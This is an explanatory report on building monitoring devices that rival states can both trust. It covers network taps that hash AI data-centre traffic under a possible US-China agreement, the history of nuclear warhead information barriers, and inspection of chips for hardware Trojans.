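# How rival states can trust the devices that monitor an arms control agreement

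## What must each side be sure of before it accepts a monitoring device?

Arms control verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Inspectors do part of this in person, and instruments do the rest. These include cameras, radiation detectors and, in recent proposals for artificial intelligence (AI), devices that record a data centre's traffic. Most modern instruments contain chips and software that at least one of the two states did not make. The monitored state must therefore be sure that the instrument will not pass its secrets to a rival, and the monitoring state must be sure that the readings are true. A device has to satisfy both states, because either can refuse to sign the agreement.

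Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to rule out certain uses of AI, and B may check what A's largest data centre is doing. B supplies a network tap, a device that copies or relays the traffic on a data link, and technicians fit it to the cables that join A's data centre to the outside world. Those cables carry users' questions, the AI model's answers and, occasionally, files as valuable as the model itself. The tap sends B only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. B cannot rebuild the traffic from them, but it can use them later to check A's records. The example follows a design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, intended for data centres with 100,000 AI chips or more. The design exists only on paper, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for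 a few months.

In this research, the state that wants to show that it complies (A) is called the prover, and the state or international body that checks (B) is called the verifier. Nuclear texts call the prover the host and the verifier the monitoring party or inspector. In a reciprocal agreement each state plays both roles, so A would also supply a tap for B's data centres. This moderates what either can demand, because if A insists on the right to take B's tap apart, B will want to take A's apart too.

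### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. Anyone who has the text can repeat the calculation and get the same hash, but there should be no better way to recover the text from the hash than guessing. Finding two different texts with the same hash by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

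These properties let a hash serve as a commitment, a record that fixes data without showing it. Suppose A's data centre sends out a reply on Monday and B receives the hash. On Friday B asks to check that reply. A must then produce data that give the same hash, which is impossible if anyone has altered even one letter of the reply. The check happens in an evaluation environment, a sealed set of computers that lets out only an agreed result, so B learns whether the reply was within the rules without reading it. The tap also signs each hash with its own secret key. *If you can't trust then verify* explains that the signature shows which device produced the hash, so neither side can later forge a record or disown one.

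B can check a random sample of A's records instead of all of them. If A has misreported a fraction p of its records and B picks k records at random, B will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data centre handles. This works because the hashes commit A to all its records before it knows which ones B will pick.

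A hash conceals the contents only if they are hard to guess, a condition that accounts of the scheme often omit. If a reply could only be "yes" or "no", B could hash both words and see which one matched. The standard remedy is to mix a long random number into the data before hashing it. The danger is smaller in the proposed tap because the device hashes slices of the raw traffic stream rather than single replies.

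### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control has long had names for the two worries. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), a talk given in Beijing to American and Chinese arms control specialists, defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that sensitive information stays secure. It defines authentication as the process by which the monitoring party gains confidence that its readings reflect the true state of the thing measured.

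For the tap, certification means that A is confident the device sends out only hashes of the traffic. Authentication means that B knows the box in A's building is the one it supplied, that all the traffic runs through it, and that the hashes were computed from that traffic and not from a harmless substitute.

If A, the monitored state, builds the tap, it can be sure that no secrets leak, because its own engineers designed the circuits. But B, the verifying state, cannot be sure that the device doesn't skip the traffic of a forbidden workload, or hash innocent traffic that A prepared in advance. If B builds the tap instead, it can trust the hashes, but A must accept a rival's electronics on the cable that carries all its traffic, where they could leak its secrets.

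The hashes make A's position worse. A genuine hash and an encrypted secret both look like random noise to anyone who lacks the data behind them, so a dishonest tap could send encrypted secrets in place of hashes. At 100,000 hashes a second, it could leak up to 3.2 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in under four days.

A might ask to take B's tap apart before it is installed. But once A's engineers have had the device to themselves for a week, B no longer knows what they put back. If B then examines it again, A once more can't be sure what is inside. Whichever side builds the device or handles it last can satisfy itself that the device is sound, but this does not satisfy the other side. Marleau met the same difficulty with any digital computer placed between a host and an inspector. The host will want to own the computer and vet it thoroughly, and the inspector then needs some way to know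 that the code does what it should. A neutral third state would not remove the problem, since A and B would both have to trust that state and everyone who supplies it.

### Why it matters who made the chips

Rival states cannot rely on a safeguard that buyers have in ordinary commerce, where different firms design, manufacture and operate a chip. Each firm has a reputation to lose, and one may expose another's cheating. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. It assumes the same of the verifier, which may try to steal the prover's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data.

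Much familiar evidence loses its value under that assumption. If A's data centre operator hands over its logs, A's chipmaker vouches for the hardware and A's regulator audits them both, all three assurances still come from B's opponent. A has just as little reason to accept a guarantee from the company in B that designed the tap. The working draft also lists what a state should distrust even after inspecting it: any information-processing chip that it did not fabricate and assemble at home, and any software that it neither wrote nor can verify by formal proof. Part of the reason is that many parties handle a chip before it is installed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others, who found no single checking technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Methods of tampering include compromising design blocks bought from outside firms and swapping the silicon inside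 the package, and nobody can patch such a change once the device is in place.

This scenario is deliberately pessimistic, and real rivals may be less well organised, but it is sensible to design for because an arrangement that survives it will survive milder cases. However, designing for it rules out relying on the security features already in commercial chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of on-chip monitoring. The design also requires each state to make chips at home, and few can make advanced ones. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A tap that does little except hash should work with much simpler parts than an AI processor needs, so states could more easily make chips for the tap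 than for the machines it monitors.

### Two ways to earn trust

One answer is supply-chain assurance, in which both sides trust the device because they know where it came from and what is in it. A and B would agree on a design that both can read, follow the chips through manufacture and delivery, and examine finished samples for anything that does not belong, such as a hardware Trojan (a hidden, deliberate change that makes a chip misbehave or leak information). If this works, they have a mutually trusted device, meaning one whose internal workings both sides accept. Several of the larger proposals for AI agreements rely at least partly on this approach. Baker and colleagues describe network taps as "mutually vetted devices". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres with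 a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computers can test confidential records without exposing them.

The other answer is passive observation, which leaves the device unilaterally trusted. B builds the tap, and A does not have to trust its internals. A receives copies of the tap's input and output, recomputes the hashes on its own machines and checks whether they agree. The copies come from a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics that divides the light in a fibre into two identical signals. A cannot use the splitter to alter what B receives, and anything B sends through that fibre also reaches A. Cankaya and colleagues build their design on this principle, and in the working draft the only parts that both states must be able to inspect are simple analogue components such as splitters and one-way optical links.

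### What a trusted tap leaves open

Even if both states fully accepted the tap, B would learn only about the data centre it is attached to. Baker and colleagues split verification into four goals. For declared uses of computing power, the goals are to confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the goals are to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no hidden ones exist. The design by Cankaya and colleagues addresses unexplained activity at known data centres and supplies raw evidence for the checks on declared uses, but it does not cover hidden data centres.

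Finding those sites relies on satellites, power records, informants and the tracking of chip sales. It may well be the weaker half of any agreement, and a state that can hide enough chips elsewhere has little need to deceive the tap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using public sources, and located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though intelligence services can presumably do better.

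At best, the tap can supply reliable evidence of whether A kept the rules the negotiators chose. Choosing those rules is a separate matter. B might establish beyond doubt that A trained a model with fewer than the agreed number of operations, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say of their own proposals that showing a party kept a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose.

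### The state of the talks

No AI agreement between states provides for monitoring of this kind. But the United States and China have begun to make promises to each other about AI, which makes it somewhat urgent to work out how to check them. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But at the September meeting, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

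Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the public announcements include no way to check it. Just before the summit, public statements had also not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

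The American and Chinese chip industries are separating. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent described China as trying to expand its own supply. As this continues, each side will have even less reason to trust the other's hardware without checking it.

Five days after the summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries might verify commitments on AI. They begin with the step before any device, which is to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research on the mechanisms to proceed in a way that both countries can trust.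 They conclude that the mechanisms vary in readiness and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters on the chip and proofs of how a model was trained, were still in research and development.

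## How did nuclear arms control try to build devices both sides could trust?

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on the same problem for decades, but with warheads rather than data centres. The host (the prover) declares that a sealed container holds a genuine warhead, and the inspector (the verifier) has to confirm this without learning how the warhead is made. American officials once doubted this was possible. The United States rehearsed inspections of warhead dismantlement in 1967, and a 1969 report concluded that even the least intrusive inspections would reveal many classified design details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

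Treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the difficulty by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can see. These treaties count warheads only through the delivery vehicles that carry them, as Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspecting individual weapons.

### The information barrier

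Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, and its radiation helps to identify the weapon. Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, but the full spectrum also depends on the material's mass and shape, so an inspector who had it could work out part of the design. Since the early 1990s, laboratories have tried to prevent this with information barriers, measuring systems that keep the data inside a closed unit and display only the result of an agreed test.

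The host places the container in front of a detector, which turns each gamma ray or neutron into an electrical pulse. Electronics inside the barrier sort the pulses by energy. A processor then calculates a property of the object and compares it with a threshold the two states agreed beforehand. The unit shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail, and erases everything else. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), settled on three tests, which Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) list in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The object had to contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be 0.1 or less, as in weapons material, and the plutonium had to weigh more than an agreed minimum.

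Specialists call such properties attributes. The alternative is to compare objects with a template. The barrier first records the spectrum of a warhead the inspector has reason to believe is real, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, and then checks whether other objects match it. This method works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours. However, the template is itself secret, and someone has to store it safely between inspections.

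A barrier also makes authentication harder. An inspector who could see the spectrum could look for errors or signs of a fake, but a green light offers nothing to examine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well also keeps the inspector from the information that could confirm the host's declaration. In this respect the nuclear problem is harder than that of the network tap, because a hash lets B check the underlying record later, whereas the barrier destroys the record.

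In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) say that the host will most likely supply the barrier as well when the items are sensitive. The inspector then has to worry about a hidden switch, which lets a device pass every test and still give a false result in a real inspection.

### How the two sides check a device

By 2001 American specialists had assembled most of the methods that later projects would use, many of which concern the design of the device. Kouzes and Fuller recommended complete documentation, hardware that only takes the measurement, and little or no operating system. They would sometimes choose an older processor over a faster one with features nobody needs. Each extra function makes authentication more work, because someone has to show that it hides nothing. Inspectors should also rebuild the software from its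 source code and confirm that the installed copy is identical.

The two sides can then test the device on radioactive sources whose contents they know. A barrier can run in an open mode that shows the data from these unclassified sources, then switch to a secure mode for the warhead. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) of Sandia National Laboratories told a Norwegian study group that such tests find design errors and broken parts but will not detect a hidden switch. Realistic tests are also hard to arrange, because a convincing source would contain kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacArthur and colleagues could not see how to place one in the device without the host knowing which source it was.

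Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures show whether anyone has opened the device between inspections. If a camera also watches the seal, a cheat must defeat two safeguards at once, as Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) note in *Authentication Procedures*. Tolk also recommended "blind buys", in which a state buys processors and memory chips anonymously to give an adversary less chance to alter them first. But the protection lasts only while the buyer keeps control of the parts. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts even a standard commercial instrument as the host's equipment if the host was the last to have sole possession of it.

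Random selection addresses the problem of who had the device last. Suppose the two states build ten identical units. The host examines all ten in private until it is sure that none will leak secrets. The inspector then picks one unit for the measurement and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The host had the last private access to the unit that will measure its warhead, but it did not know which units the inspector would take apart. If it altered all ten, the inspector takes home an altered unit to study. If it altered only one, that unit had a one-in-ten chance of being picked for the measurement. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool.

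Random selection has practical limits. Once a unit has measured a warhead, it may hold secrets, so the host will not let it leave, and Tolk says random selection is then no longer possible. The method also uses up spare units, and both sides must keep watch over the chosen unit until it is inspected. Most importantly, the laboratory must be able to recognise an alteration, which is doubtful for a modern chip.

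### The Los Alamos procedure

MacArthur and colleagues combined these methods into a single procedure. In most earlier projects one state had built a device and satisfied itself that it worked, and the other had then received a chance, often a very limited one, to check it. They proposed that the two states should instead:

1. develop the device together, with each keeping an identical reference copy;
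2. let the host certify several units;
3. let the inspector choose at random one unit to use and at least one to take away, with the rest under joint seal as spares;
4. let the inspector examine the removed units at home;
5. test the chosen unit together at the host's site;
6. use it for the inspection.

Part of their case is that nearly all the design principles they listed, including simplicity, modular parts and full documentation, serve both certification and authentication. Neither state wants the other to install a "black box" that it cannot understand. The two sides conflict mainly over who handles the device last, and random selection is one way to settle this.

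The host demands complete confidence while the inspector must accept "appropriate" confidence, which arguably still gives the host an advantage. MacArthur and colleagues reply that reciprocity and the inspector's own veto restrain the host. This is persuasive for a reciprocal treaty between equals, but less so for one where only one side has much to inspect.

The procedure has a more serious limitation when applied to AI. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to the agreement, and set aside the case in which one is not. Cankaya's working draft assumes the opposite. Random selection might still deter a state that plans to cheat, but joint development would let its engineers closely study everything they needed to defeat.

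The Los Alamos team also noted that nobody had comprehensively studied which tests a host could allow on site, and that the practicalities of random selection were poorly understood. Kouzes and colleagues expected that the cost of authentication would rise ever more steeply with the confidence required and that confidence would never reach 100%, so policymakers would have to decide how much confidence was enough.

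### What the joint projects built

Around 2000 the United States and Russia had an immediate use for such devices. The United States was paying for a storage facility at Mayak, in Russia, to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons, and wanted evidence that the material came from weapons. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated an attribute system with an information barrier at Los Alamos. MacArthur and colleagues cite the system as an example of a device that the host designed, built and certified before the inspector had any input. They describe a US-Russian project called AVNG as a partial demonstration of joint development that explored some of the issues but was not truly joint.

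The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and took nearly 200 meetings, aimed to put surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. The negotiators chose to accept material in secret shapes without trying to prove that it came from warheads, because they thought trying to prove this carried too much security and proliferation risk. To support the Initiative, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes, using four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. The system ran on Intel 386 and 486 processors, the chips used in ordinary office computers at the time, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019).

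The Initiative's experts demonstrated a prototype barrier, and their working group reported at the end of the project that it had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. That conclusion was too favorable, because the group still had not settled how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Cliff and colleagues describe the two options it considered. If the IAEA built the system, the states might need 18 months to review it. If the states built several copies, the IAEA could take one away and seal the others. The group thought the second option more workable.

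It closed largely for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its own into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement, and the new Bush and Putin administrations had other priorities.

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Norwegian experts had warned that countries without nuclear weapons might distrust even a reliable information barrier if they had not helped develop it. The two countries therefore agreed on a joint design, and each built a prototype. The device checked for cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, inside a mock warhead and showed a red or green light. Its electronics were simple, with an 8-bit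 microcontroller and standard commercial parts, and the two countries published the circuit diagrams and software. They also staged exercises in managed access, in which the host escorts inspectors through sensitive buildings under agreed rules.

The modular design made inspection easier. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one removed. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is where an inspector would most want to look for a hidden switch. A second prototype measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. Cliff and colleagues say that the first devices were meant more to test whether the two kinds of state could work together than to measure real warheads. The project showed that they could, although Britain and Norway are allies and the mock warhead held no secrets.

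Sandia took the template approach with a system called TRIS, which had two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure, one on the secret side and one on the open side. A predecessor of TRIS had been confirming the identity of stored plutonium pits at the American Pantex plant since 1994. It was used regularly on real weapon components, but the United States was checking its own stock with its own equipment, so no rival had to trust the system.

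### Old processors and analogue circuits

Kütt and Glaser thought most of these devices were more complex than their designers intended. Even their own first barrier, built in 2015, ran Linux on a modern chip whose maker kept the design secret. For the next one, they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors.

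Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. First, it is so limited that a hidden function would be extremely difficult to fit in. Second, it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s or 1980s planted a flaw that is still undiscovered and would defeat a barrier nobody had yet designed.

The Apple IIe barrier follows the template method. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares the inspected object with the template using a chi-squared test:

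χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected object and Tᵢ is the count for the template. The sum is small if the two match. Negotiators would have to agree on how large a sum to accept, because warheads vary in age and manufacture. In tests with small laboratory sources, the machine distinguished subtle differences and produced a spectrum essentially as good as a modern instrument's.

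However, the computer needed two new expansion cards, one to power the detector and one to digitise its pulses, and the argument from age does not cover their parts. It also does not cover every 6502, because a company still makes the chip, so the two states would need a way to tell an old one from a recent copy. A processor that runs at one million cycles a second would also be too slow for the network tap, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to handle millions of packets a second.

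In May 2026 Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, went further and removed digital processors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* describes a device they built from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, each about a centimetre across. An inspector can X-ray any of these parts or cut it open. The team considers it impossible with current techniques to rule out undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a digital chip.

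Their method sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons at particular energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the arrival time gives the energy. The voltage on a capacitor rises steadily after each pulse and acts as a clock. At one set voltage, a gate opens to let detector signals through to a counter, and at a second it closes. The circuit shorts every signal outside this window to ground, so the device never records a spectrum. Only 15 components handle the raw signal, and a row of lights shows the final count in binary.

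The count alone might still reveal something about the warhead. To prevent this, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam when measuring both the reference object and the inspected object. The inspector can see whether the two counts agree but cannot tell how much of the absorption is due to the foil. In the experiment, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, representing a real warhead component, from plates of depleted uranium, representing a fake.

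Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not defined a certification procedure or dealt with authentication of the detector, power supply, cables or neutron source. Even so, their design is probably the clearest demonstration so far that a useful barrier can work without a processor. It works because the inspector needs only two counts from two time windows, and it would not suit a device that had to do much computing.

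### Zero-knowledge measurement

Another way to protect the secret is never to record it. In computer science, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads, which compares an inspected object with a trusted reference by passing neutrons through both.

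Suppose that 700 neutrons would reach a detector at one point behind a genuine warhead. The host knows this figure and secretly preloads the detector with 300 counts, so that the total will be 1,000. It preloads every other detector to reach the same total. A genuine warhead then produces 1,000 counts everywhere, a uniform image that contains no design information. If a fake lets 800 neutrons through at that point, the detector shows 1,100 and the inspector sees the difference. Neutron counts vary at random, so the host gives the preloads a matching random variation to keep the scatter around 1,000 from revealing anything.

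The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at the last minute which set goes behind the inspected object and which goes behind the reference. A host that has prepared two different sets has a 50% chance of being caught each time. Random selection is therefore applied to the preloaded data as well as the equipment.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested key parts of the idea. Their detectors hold tiny droplets in a gel, and neutrons turn some droplets into visible bubbles, so the detectors need no electronics. The experiment confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

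One weakness is that if the host can pass off a fake as the reference warhead, every matching fake will pass too. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) reviewed the proposal and found that it added significant constraints on keeping track of the reference between inspections, though they thought last-minute selection could be valuable. The inspector also has to trust the detector material. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) addresses that problem with a passive sensor designed to produce trustworthy data without electronics or conventional cryptography.

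### Did thirty years of work fail?

Recent AI proposals take a pessimistic view of this history. Cankaya's working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, in the version on the forum LessWrong, says nuclear researchers "failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs", meaning chips designed for a single task. As support, it quotes a review, which it does not name, as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". *If you can't trust then verify* repeats this claim without a source but changes "vulnerabilities" to "hidden functionality". That alters the meaning, since many vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. The quotation should carry little weight until someone identifies its source.

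Kütt and Glaser provide better evidence for a similar conclusion. They wrote in 2019 that no viable and widely accepted barrier had emerged after almost thirty years. No system had met both of their conditions at once, which were that the host would allow measurements on classified items and that the inspector would have high confidence in the result. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, also describe the double assurance as a continuing challenge, which programmable devices make harder. Both pairs were introducing their own designs, so they had some reason to stress the defects of earlier ones. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* is more favourable, reporting very good progress on the technical problems of verifying warhead reductions.

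Rivals did accept some simpler devices, which the claim of failure also leaves out. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told the two apart with neutron detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors also spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed neutron detectors with commercial counters, though mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024).

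| Device | Electronics | Did two states accept it? | Did inspectors use it under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF neutron detectors | Neutron counting | Yes | Yes |
| New START neutron detectors | Commercial counters | Yes | Yes, for simple counts |
| Trilateral Initiative system | Intel 386 and 486 processors | Not fully; authentication stayed open | No |
| TRIS | PC-class processor | No | No |
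| UK-Norway barrier | 8-bit microcontroller | Yes, as a trial between allies | No |
| Apple IIe barrier | 6502 processor | No, a laboratory prototype | No |
| Bubble detectors | None | No, a laboratory experiment | No |
| Analogue barrier | About 500 separate parts | No, a laboratory prototype | No |

No information barrier has been used under a treaty, but no treaty has called for one either. The US-Russian agreements limited delivery vehicles, and the Trilateral Initiative ended before either state had to decide whether to let a barrier measure its real warhead components. The barriers' absence from treaties is therefore not evidence that they failed, because rivals never put them to the test. Nuclear verification as a whole has done fairly well without them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures of the stronger systems, although there were at most a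 few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

The history does support a narrower form of Cankaya's claim. None of these projects found a way for an inspector to show that a rival's programmable chip had no hidden function, and the most promising recent designs leave such chips out. Cankaya's exception for minimal ASICs may even be too generous, since none of the eight prototypes that Kütt and Glaser compare uses one as its processor. A barrier can be built from a few hundred parts because it only has to give a yes-or-no result about a single object. A network tap has to hash a data centre's traffic as it passes, which requires modern chips.

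## Can inspection show that a chip does only what it should?

To assure the supply chain of a network tap, an inspector has to rule out a hardware Trojan among millions of transistors. Tests on the finished chip will probably miss a Trojan because it can stay dormant until one particular 128-bit value arrives. They would miss a hidden switch in a warhead monitor for the same reason. Inspectors therefore have to examine how the chip was designed and built.

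Brotz treats this as a chain of comparisons. The two states agree on a list of what the device may do, then check each stage of development against the one before. At every stage they ask whether the device has all the agreed functions and no others. For a chip, they have to establish four claims:

1. The published design is harmless.
2. The layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire, matches the design.
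3. The manufactured chip matches the layout.
4. The firmware, meaning the basic software stored on the chip, matches what both sides approved.

Some of these comparisons can be exact. An inspector can hash a file and compare the result with the hash of an approved copy, which leaves almost no doubt about whether the two files match. Other comparisons are functional, meaning that the inspector must decide whether two different descriptions, such as program code and a circuit diagram, specify the same behavior. These leave more room for error, and Brotz wrote in 2019 that many of the tools for them were still being researched or did not exist.

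### Is the design harmless?

Engineers write a chip's design in a language that resembles program code. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The specification for a tap might require its output link to carry only the hash of each slice of traffic, at fixed intervals. A hidden trigger would make the proof fail, because the output would differ from the hash for at least one input.

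The proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification leaves out timing, a design could pass and still leak information through small delays. A proof about the chip's logic also does not cover its radio emissions.

Size also limits what inspection can show. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware or software, though they thought AI could reduce the cost. They cite seL4, published in 2009, as the first general-purpose operating system with a proof that its code is correct. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. These differences matter most for the evaluation environment, which has to run complex software, whereas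 a tap may need none.

### Why an untrusted designer is harder than an untrusted factory

Research on hardware Trojans often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. The designer's layout then serves as a trusted reference, and any difference between it and the chip is suspicious. An inspector can find such differences without understanding what the chip does.

If the designer is dishonest, the chip can match its layout and still contain a backdoor. The inspector therefore has to understand the purpose of each part and judge whether an odd circuit is a mistake, a shortcut or a deliberate weakness. The designer usually also holds the keys used to approve firmware updates and supplies the reference hashes for checking firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could revoke the designer's keys and produce the reference hashes together.

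With joint development, as in the Los Alamos procedure, neither state would have to accept the other's finished design. If a design is small enough for both states to verify formally, it also matters much less who wrote it.

### Does the layout match the design?

Software converts the design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, then places the gates and routes the wires. An inspector could repeat these steps and compare the results, but the software may not produce the same layout twice. The work also takes a lot of computing power, since a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, according to an Amazon figure cited by Baker and colleagues.

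The alternative is circuit extraction. The inspector identifies each gate from its shape and traces the wires to recover a netlist (a list of the gates and their connections), then uses software to test whether it is logically equivalent to the original. Chip designers run similar checks to catch their own errors, so tools exist for ordinary digital logic. Each state would want to use its own tools, because a corrupted one could hide a change. Baker and colleagues still listed matching a scanned layout to its design among the main research challenges.

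States could avoid part of this work by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. The factory then knows less about what to sabotage, and inspectors can check the loaded bitstream exactly against an approved copy. But they first have to show that the approved copy implements the agreed design, which is hard because manufacturers usually keep the bitstream format secret. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found no peer-reviewed public tool that could recover an arbitrary circuit from a bitstream. Open-source projects can do part of the job. Inspectors would also have to check the FPGA itself, which is a complex chip.

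### Does the chip match the layout?

To compare a chip with its layout, a laboratory removes the packaging with acid or a milling machine and then takes off the chip's layers one at a time (delayering). A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and identifies the wires and transistors. The process destroys the chip, and a mistake can ruin a layer, so Karadağ and colleagues say perfect results require several copies of the chip.

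Inspectors who have the layout only need to look for differences between it and the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this approach on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Together the chips contained 3,410,580 standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation.

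Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a test in which a red team made ten changes per chip. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files. The red team added four logic cells where the layout should have had only filler, and replaced six cells with different ones. A blue team then had to find the differences without knowing where they were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are, and compared each cell with others of the same type.

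The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It found all 16 added cells, and its search for them raised only 21 false alarms. Photographing a chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the software needed another two to five hours. Dirt caused 161 false alarms. On the smallest chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. A better microscope would help, but Steffen Becker, a member of the team, told the trade fair COMPAMED that one would cost several million dollars.

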